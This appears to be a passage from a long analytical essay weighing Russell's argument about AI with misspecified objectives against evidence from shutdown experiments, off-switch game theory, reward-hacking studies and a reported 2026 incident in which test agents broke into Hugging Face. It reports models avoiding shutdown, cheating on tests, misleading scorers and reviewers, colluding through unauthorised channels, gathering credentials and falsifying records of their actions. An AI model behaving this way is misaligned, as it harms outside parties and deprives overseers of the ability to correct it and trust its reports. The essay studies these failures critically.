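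Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the concession in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, the climate system ranks plans by their predicted distance from 280 ppm. A plan that lets people reset the target to 300 ends up 20 ppm away, so the system would rank it low.

Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. Most objectives people set are jobs, and a machine can't do a job while it is off. So his results weaken the claim about all possible goals more than they weaken Russell's claim about the goals people insert. The length of the job also matters. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

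### Paying a machine to accept shutdown

A simple remedy would be to reward the machine for shutting down. Elliott Thornley explains in *The shutdown problem* that the makers want a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

He proves that it is hard to make a machine leave its shutdown button alone by adjusting the points it gets for shutting down. Suppose the objective awards 10 points for carrying on and 9 for shutting down. If the machine can tamper with the button without losing points, it will stop anyone from pressing it. If shutting down earns 11 points instead, the machine will immediately press the button itself. The theorem depends on six assumptions, including that the machine has consistent preferences and isn't averse to tampering in itself.

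Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem ignores the effect of asking the machine to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and a machine that cares what people want may also prefer to obey. Thorstad argues that to conclude that catastrophe follows, defenders must also assume the machine is badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

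Whether people could correct a system is closely tied to whether it cares what they want. The system in the carbon dioxide example is indifferent by construction, because its formula gives no weight to what anyone wants. A system that has learned some concern for people might accept shutdown for the same reason that it wouldn't flood a town. Evidence that a machine cares about human objections therefore counts against both the claim that it would be indifferent and the claim that people couldn't correct it, so the two steps of the argument aren't independent.

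Evidence from tests on language models is mixed. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared.

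The models had a task to finish and little reason to think that the shutdown mattered, so the result looks more like a conflict between instructions than a drive to survive. Thorstad also points out that nothing in the test could cause serious harm and that most of the failures to shut down came from one model. Still, Russell claimed that machines would get round an off switch without anyone giving them a wish to live, and these models did so while working through a list of maths problems.

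Some researchers have tried to build systems that have no preference about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained small agents that collect coins in a grid and can lengthen the game by pressing a button. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in games of any given length, while choosing the length more or less at random. Thorstad objects that such agents collect fewer coins overall. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the ordinary agent is to resist shutdown.

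### Earning trust on small tasks

A system would need the means to resist correction, and critics doubt that anyone would provide them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a system must prove reliable on small tasks before anyone gives it large ones. A system that followed instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail at the small tasks.

Pinker makes a similar argument from the record of engineering. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from each accident and changed the rules. He finds it absurd that the same societies would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world. He adds that a superintelligence without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because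 it would need people to build its processors and connect it to the machinery.

This is a good objection to the carbon dioxide example as Russell tells it. A climate agency would first run the system in simulation, then perhaps on one capture plant, and would not extend it to a second plant if it proposed killing the neighbours. The point about the vat is weaker now because AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026 without anyone granting them access.

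Pinker's accident figures come from machines that killed a few people at a time, so the survivors could regulate them afterwards. People couldn't learn in the same way from a failure that spread in hours or left nobody able to respond. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on frequent updates has a similar limit, since people must check more often as the machine works faster. But some steps stay slow however fast the system thinks. Pinker notes that it has to learn about the world at the pace of events, and physical work such as pouring the concrete for a capture plant also takes time.

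Competition shortens testing. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today, and he writes that the prospect of such systems is already driving massive investment and rivalry between states. A company that spends three years testing its system on small tasks may lose the market to one that spends six months. Russell expects early failures to make firms want strict standards, because an accident damages the whole industry, but he is less hopeful about enforcement, given how badly governments have done at stopping malicious software.

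People may also notice the harm late, or notice it and carry on. Russell cites Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming against Pinker's appeal to safety culture. The two nuclear accidents partly support Pinker, because people did respond to them. Italy gave up nuclear power, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Global warming is the better counterexample. The harm has built up over decades and people know its cause. They could physically switch off every coal-fired power station tomorrow, but they don't because they depend on the electricity.

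Good behaviour on small tasks may also not carry over to large ones. If a system completes 3,000 independent errands without a serious failure, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one errand in a thousand. That bound applies only to errands of the same kind, so it doesn't cover the first job on which the system could better achieve its objective by disabling its off switch.

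Thorstad examines a formal model of this worry by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that gives the right behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the system can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. A sufficiently patient system with this second function will keep running. The more such states there are, the less likely the system is to shut down.

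Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. He is surely right that trained systems generalise better than the model allows. But the climate system that accepted its maintenance pauses hadn't generalised badly, because it applied the same objective throughout. Resistance served that objective only in the case that the earlier tests hadn't included. To rule this out, makers have to test the system when it believes that resistance would succeed, which is difficult to arrange safely.

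### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. He formalises this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. *The off-switch game*, which he and three colleagues analysed, is a small case of an assistance game.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a person can press a robot's off switch, but the robot can disable it. The robot has an action in mind whose value to the person is *u*, and it doesn't know *u*. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows *u* and chooses well, she allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it otherwise. The expected values are:

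Acting at once: E[*u*]

Waiting: E[max(*u*, 0)]

Waiting is always worth at least as much as acting at once or switching off, because the person allows an action if its outcome would be good and stops it if the outcome would be bad, which gives a value of zero instead of a loss.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the action being worth +10 and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If a well-informed person may veto the action, she allows it if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. It needs no separate rule about obedience, because the veto helps it achieve its objective.

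A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing from letting a person veto its actions. If an action is certainly worth +10, waiting for approval is also worth +10 when the person is sure to allow it, and less when the person might stop it by mistake. The paper therefore finds that a traditional agent has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the person is perfectly rational.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats Thornley's problem as another special case of an assistance game, in which the person's message to the machine includes her willingness to shut it down.

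### Where the remedy breaks

Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly, either by blocking a good action or by allowing a bad one. In the example, waiting is then worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below one third. This threshold is high, but it falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for someone who never errs | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
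|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that whether an agent should defer to a person depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the person's. A machine that learns quickly soon becomes more confident in its own decisions and defers less. This is fine if its confidence is justified, since it should then be right more often than the person. If its confidence is misplaced, it stops deferring in the cases where people most need the off switch.

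Russell acknowledges that a machine's uncertainty about what people want makes no practical difference if the machine has no way of getting further evidence. It then behaves like a machine with a fixed, average objective, so its uncertainty protects people only while it still expects to learn from them.

It is also difficult for a machine to learn what people want from the choices they make. If it assumed that every move in a chess game was deliberate, it would conclude that the losing player wanted to lose. It needs a good model of human error before it can learn from human choices. Preferences also change, and Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. If the machine persuaded people not to use their veto, the veto would do little to protect them.

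Correction is also harder when the machine has information that the person lacks. Suppose a robot running a chemical plant can tell that a pressure gauge has broken and that the pressure is normal. The operator sees only the alarming reading and will stop the plant. If the robot can't explain in time, it serves the operator's wishes better by disabling the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such gaps in knowledge give a machine new incentives to disable the switch, even when the person is perfectly rational. The machine can always defer to a fully informed person, but giving the person somewhat more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

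A deeper problem arises if the robot's prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, excludes the truth. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that the safety of the scheme depends on the robot's makers getting the prior roughly right. Suppose the robot starts with a one-in-a-million chance that the action is bad, and expects people to decide wrongly 5% of the time. Each independent veto multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 19. After four vetoes the robot still expects going ahead to do more good than harm, and after the fifth it expects more harm than good. If the prior gives the bad outcome no chance, no number of vetoes will change the robot's estimate, because it has to explain every one of them as a mistake.

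Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. For example, a frightened or misinformed operator may press the off switch for reasons that have little to do with the machine's action.

A machine may prefer not to learn something even when the information is free, odd as that sounds. Gallow describes a case in which a reliable predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back. If she learns what it foresaw, she will have no reason to hand one back, so she should expect to find that it gave her nothing. On one respectable theory of rational choice, she therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid being told, hands one back, and expects to be left with 9. Few real decisions look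 like this, but the case means that the makers have to get right how the machine chooses, as well as its uncertainty.

### Who would hand over the controls

The carbon dioxide example doesn't explain how the system became able to kill everyone. A real project would give the system powers one at a time, and people could take back some of those powers much more easily than others.

| Power | Who would have to grant it | How people could withdraw it |
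|---|---|---|
| Reading instruments and proposing plans | A climate agency | Ignore the proposals |
| Spending the capture budget | Finance ministries | Freeze the accounts |
| Running capture plants and power grids | Operators and regulators | Return to manual control, while trained staff remain |
| Changing or copying its own software | Its developer | Restore an old version, if no copies are running elsewhere |
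| Killing people on a large scale | Nobody with a climate target in mind | Very hard once the system has it |

Capturing carbon requires roughly the first three. It doesn't require a germ laboratory or an army, so the system would have to acquire the means to kill people without permission, perhaps by spending the budget through front companies. That would take large-scale deception, probably over months, and auditors could catch it at many points. A superintelligence might outwit the auditors, but the scenario then depends much more on its superior intelligence than on a badly worded target.

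In the version where the system persuades people to have fewer children, it needs only an audience, which a public agency might give it without much thought. But birth registers would show a sharp fall within a year or two, and because the method is so slow, people would have decades to respond, if they connected the fall with the system and still wanted to reverse it.

Withdrawing the system's powers becomes more disruptive as the project goes on. In the first year, disconnecting it from the grid might cause a few days of disruption. Thirty years into a 49-year programme, the engineers who once ran the grid by hand have retired, and disconnecting the system could black out whole countries. Russell illustrates this kind of dependence with E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people have let machines take over running their civilisation. The off switch still works in such a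 world, but using it may do more immediate harm than leaving the machine on. Withdrawing the powers is least disruptive early on, but that is also when the system has given people the least reason to do it.

Russell's remedy would help here if the makers chose the prior well. A machine whose prior allowed that people might care about staying alive would rate a plan to remove them as probably disastrous, and would ask before acting. But suppose the makers were unsure only whether the target should be 280 ppm or 300, and built the prior around that doubt. The machine would be uncertain about the objective, as Russell recommends, but if people objected to the plan, it could treat their objections only as evidence that they preferred 300.

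## What misspecified objectives have done in real systems

Developers have trained many systems on objectives that differ from what they wanted, though nobody has built a climate system like Russell's. The results range from a simulated car that doesn't join a motorway to hundreds of agents breaking into a company's servers. They allow a partial test of each step of the argument.

### Scores that rise while results get worse

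If the step about extremes is right, a more capable system should often do more damage with the same wrong objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a city in an epidemic, a patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

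One of the sudden falls happened on the simulated motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, which scored better. For example, suppose merging would slow all ten cars to 80 km/h, but nine could do 100 if the tenth stopped and never finished its journey. The average speed would be 80 km/h if the car merged and 90 if it stopped.

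Other faulty rewards did no harm. In Riverraid, rewarding the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible also raised the ordinary game score, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. Harm in five of the nine cases fits Russell's cautious "often" fairly well, though the researchers chose the nine rewards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the same effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its verdicts. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the answers with the large one. In the simplest method, the language model writes many answers and the small reward model picks the best. The large model's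 score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted for each small reward model. The score rises until d reaches α ÷ 2β, is back where it started at twice that distance, and goes on falling. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the scores for choices among up to 60,000.

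The theory of limited resources leads one to expect this rise and fall, so the result supports the step about extremes. But capability had a different effect than in the simulations. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance. The comparison involved only two sizes, so it is more a reason for caution about Pan and colleagues' trend than a refutation of it.

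Later work has confirmed the shape of the curve better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fit these results, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data, a law developers would want when deciding how many human ratings to buy.

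MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case in OpenAI's own products. An OpenAI reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their answers to fine-tune new models, and several models ended up mentioning them far too often. Nobody had asked for goblins, so the case is closer to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story than to the version with a careless instruction. It also bears on omission, although here the learned objective contained something its makers had never wanted.

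### Cheating that models can recognise

The simulated car had no information about what its passenger wanted. The same is true of an older and more famous case, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. These cases support the claims about omission and extremes, but they can't test the claim about indifference, which requires a system that can predict that people will object and carries on anyway.

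METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave OpenAI's model o3 many programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes what o3 did when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism needed for accurate timing, so it seemed almost infinitely fast.

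METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it did not recognise in every case that the user would object. Where it answered "no", the result is close to what Russell predicted in his reply to Brooks, because o3 could correctly state what people wanted and still did something else.

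How often o3 cheated varied widely between METR's two sets of tasks. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or in about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to get round and may have prompted o3 to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

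Extra instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating. METR tried several on one task, with twenty runs for each. In the figures that MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The difference could easily be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

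METR admits that the scientific version was contrived in a way the model could probably detect. A model might also treat a test as a game in which clever tricks are part of the challenge. However, people did the same tasks with a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

These results are good evidence for indifference, but weaker evidence that o3 was pursuing a fixed objective. The model received no reward for its scores on METR's tasks. METR's explanation is that it had learned to cheat on similar tasks in training, where cheating was rewarded. That fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens habits without the network adopting the reward as its goal. A habit of ignoring instructions in order to pass tests is a problem, but it needn't lead to the long-range planning that the carbon dioxide example requires.

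### When cheating spoils the measurement

A year later, the cheating was common enough to make a model's ability hard to measure. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing.

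| How METR treats attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a sound measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

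A test score is itself a proxy, and people use it to decide which jobs they can safely give a machine. This result therefore bears on loss of correction as well as on omission. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to do well on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. That process works less well if the system passes the small tasks by cheating and nobody can tell how much of its score came from cheating.

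METR nevertheless found the cheating partly reassuring. The cheating was fairly open, OpenAI had reported other incidents to METR, and OpenAI avoids training on the model's written reasoning, so the model has less pressure to hide its intentions. METR inferred that OpenAI would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. It warned that it might worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour.

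If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they reward honest work and undetected cheating alike. METR made this point in 2025 and recommended repairing the faulty test instead of punishing the model. A lack of detected cheating therefore doesn't show that a model trained this way is honest, although this sounds like an argument that no evidence could count against. An outsider would need deep access to the developer's own systems to tell an honest model from one that hides its cheating, and a short evaluation before release doesn't provide that access.

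The number of cases is also uncertain. METR compared two ways of finding cheats on runs of an older model, and together they found five. Looking for suspiciously high scores missed two of these, and a language model that read the transcripts missed one. METR's rate of 0.7% for o3 could therefore be a considerable underestimate.

### Whether cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and when they tested it on tasks that had nothing to do with cheating, it also cooperated with malicious users and sometimes attempted sabotage. This is more worrying than cheating on coding tests, which mostly harms people who rely on the model's code.

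Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. The finding suggests that a faulty reward can affect how a model treats people in situations the reward never covered, which makes it relevant to the question of indifference.

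Outsiders couldn't check the result directly, because Anthropic's models and training methods are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models learned about the cheats either from their instructions or from earlier training on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts.

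Cheating was easy to reproduce. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat in most versions of the training. After training on the documents alone, two of the four learned to cheat.

The spread to other behaviour was much less regular. One of the worst models gave misaligned answers 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. The other five tests averaged 2.4%. The comparison is also shaky, because a similar model trained without the chance to cheat became slightly more misaligned too. In one version of the experiment, the largest model ended up behaving better.

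The effect seems to be real in some models and small or absent in others. Golechha and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that a penalty for straying from the original model might encourage the model being trained to cheat from memory, without reasoning about cheating, and that less of the behaviour then carries over. They acknowledge that they hand-picked their most disturbing transcripts.

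### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent had to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular weakness in a target program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

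METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the plan failed. The designers hadn't realised that some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on those exercises began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a channel they could use to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

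The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Stealing the answers seems to have been a minor motive, since they had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any of the exercises. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, and they were trying to get round this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched it on.

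In most respects the case closely fits the first three steps of the argument. The agents sought a passing score, and harming outsiders didn't affect that score. Honest work earns nothing on an impossible exercise, so the agents searched only for dishonest methods. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. Of 533 agents already using the channel some hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in.

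The agents also gathered passwords and access rights that would be useful for many exercises. Acquiring such resources is an instrumental subgoal of the kind Omohundro and Bostrom described. Earlier tests had mostly shown cheats that each worked on only one task.

But some agents ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own attempts, to get information for the others. An optimiser that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that unless it had already given up on passing, as some of these agents had. METR found that a general inclination to help "peers" was part of the reason agents joined the attack. It didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report doesn't establish that a misspecified reward was the cause.

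The evidence on loss of correction is mixed. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Hugging Face had cut off their access by 13 July. But at least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified them on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the falsification was aimed at the scorer, not people, but the investigators had to work from the same records, so successful falsification would have misled them too.

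The incident also weakens the reassurance METR gave the month before. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which METR's June post doesn't mention. Intruding agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's account also has limits. OpenAI could redact it, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

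### Social media feeds

Russell's favourite real case is the social media feed. In *Human Compatible* he argues that a feed built to maximise clicks not only learns what its users like but can also earn more clicks by gradually making them easier to predict. He suggests that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. If he is right, an algorithm with no model of politics has already damaged democracies by maximising a simple proxy.

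The first part of this is widely accepted. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that blames YouTube's emphasis on viewing time for making users less satisfied and recommendations more extreme. Whether feeds change people's politics is harder to establish, and several groups have since tested it in randomised experiments.

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking for some users with a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the usual ranking was evidently effective at keeping people there. They saw less abusive content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. After three months, their political attitudes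 and hostility to the other party were not measurably different from those of users who kept the usual ranking.

A companion experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023), *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for more than 23,000 users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. If engagement ranking is a major cause of extremism, switching it off or diluting it should have had some effect on attitudes.

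One reply is that the users had been on the platforms for years, and three months may be too short to undo any effect this had on them. Another is that their friends, and the politicians and newspapers they followed, were still writing for an audience reached through the algorithm. Meta had also made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking around the election, so critics argued that the comparison feed was tamer than usual.

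An experiment on X gives the first reply some support. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on several current issues. People who switched the other way didn't change back, partly because the algorithm had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

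Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) shifted that dislike by changing the content more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among those who saw less hostility and colder among those who saw more. This shows that ranking can influence people, but because the researchers chose what to promote, it doesn't show what effect optimising for engagement would have.

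Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring the gap between the proxy and what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, they asked users about posts from Twitter's algorithm and from a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified angry political posts that made readers feel worse about their opponents, and readers did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preference would have reduced the anger, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

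Feeds are therefore a good example of a proxy that leaves out something users care about, and optimising it makes some of their experience worse. It is doubtful that they show optimisation producing extremes, since the measured political effects are modest. None of these experiments tests Russell's mechanism, in which the algorithm makes users more predictable. People can also still correct these systems. Meta could replace its ranking for thousands of users at any time, though it has a commercial reason to keep it for everyone else.

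### Steady pursuit or random error

Researchers who look for cheating will find failures that look purposeful, but many failures of AI systems don't look that way. A model asked to repair a program may change the wrong file on one attempt, delete a test on the next, and get it right on the third. Such a system can do damage, but it isn't pushing the world towards any particular extreme.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error is of this kind. They split it into two parts:

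error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times and gets it wrong 80 times. If it gives the same wrong answer all 80 times, most of the error is bias, as we would expect from a model steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If the wrong answers are scattered, more of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance the model's incoherence.

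Researchers tested several models available in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

Size had a less consistent effect. In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were quite noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at aiming for the right target than at pursuing it consistently.

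Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a weak model has 60 units of squared bias and 40 of variance, and a better one has 5 and 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although both kinds of error fall. The higher share of random error also doesn't make the remaining bias safe, since that bias could concern something lethal.

Still, this evidence counts against the step about extremes, at least for long tasks. The carbon dioxide example requires a system that keeps to one plan for decades. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

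In their discussion, the researchers divide bias into error from the model failing to follow its training objective and error from the objective itself being wrong. They believe the second kind was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear correct answers. But they worry that it would dominate where the objective is badly specified, because greater capability reduces the other errors and leaves that one unchanged. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a capable system with a misspecified objective, which is the case the argument is about.

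The Hugging Face incident also suggests that groups of agents can pursue a goal more steadily than their individual members. Individual agents crashed, argued and lost access to their tools, but the group kept trying to defeat the scorer for days. One incident can't establish this, especially one that people are discussing because it was so striking.

### Training the failures away

People can often repair a misspecified objective once they know the flaw, and machines may soon do much of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For up to two days, they read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor,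 checked the score and tried again.

The highest-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In seven of the ten problems, the agents' best method beat the best proposal from 28 experienced researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had one attempt and up to eight hours, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

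The experiment depended on choosing the proxy carefully. When the agents optimised a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five tests for each problem and combined them with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third averages 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. A system therefore can't score well by sacrificing one test to do better on the others, though it can still sacrifice anything the tests don't measure.

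Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by the agents that were assigned to reduce it. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that involved cheating. The researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

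In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on a combined measure of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is some evidence that people can correct capable systems before deployment, which weakens the argument's step about loss of correction.

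These results are limited to ten problems that were already "well-characterized", as the title puts it, meaning that somebody had noticed them and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could happen with problems that are harder to check. Automated researchers might produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor machines notice, and developers would then release a flawed system with more confidence than before.

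### How far these harms are from the extreme cases

The worst confirmed harm in this record is an intrusion into a company's computers, far short of the eight billion deaths in the carbon dioxide example. Part of the difference comes from the means available to the systems. A coding model that cheats can sacrifice the quality of a program, but somebody can rewrite the program, and METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)". In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the omitted attribute, program quality, had a tolerable lower bound. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had greater means and did correspondingly more harm.

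The length of the task also matters. Russell's climate system has a job that lasts decades, which gives it a strong reason to avoid permanent shutdown. An ExploitGym agent has one exercise, and some of these agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. METR's account doesn't show them trying to stay switched on, either for its own sake or for some goal beyond the test. The argument suggests that a system with a longer assignment might behave differently, but no one observed this in July.

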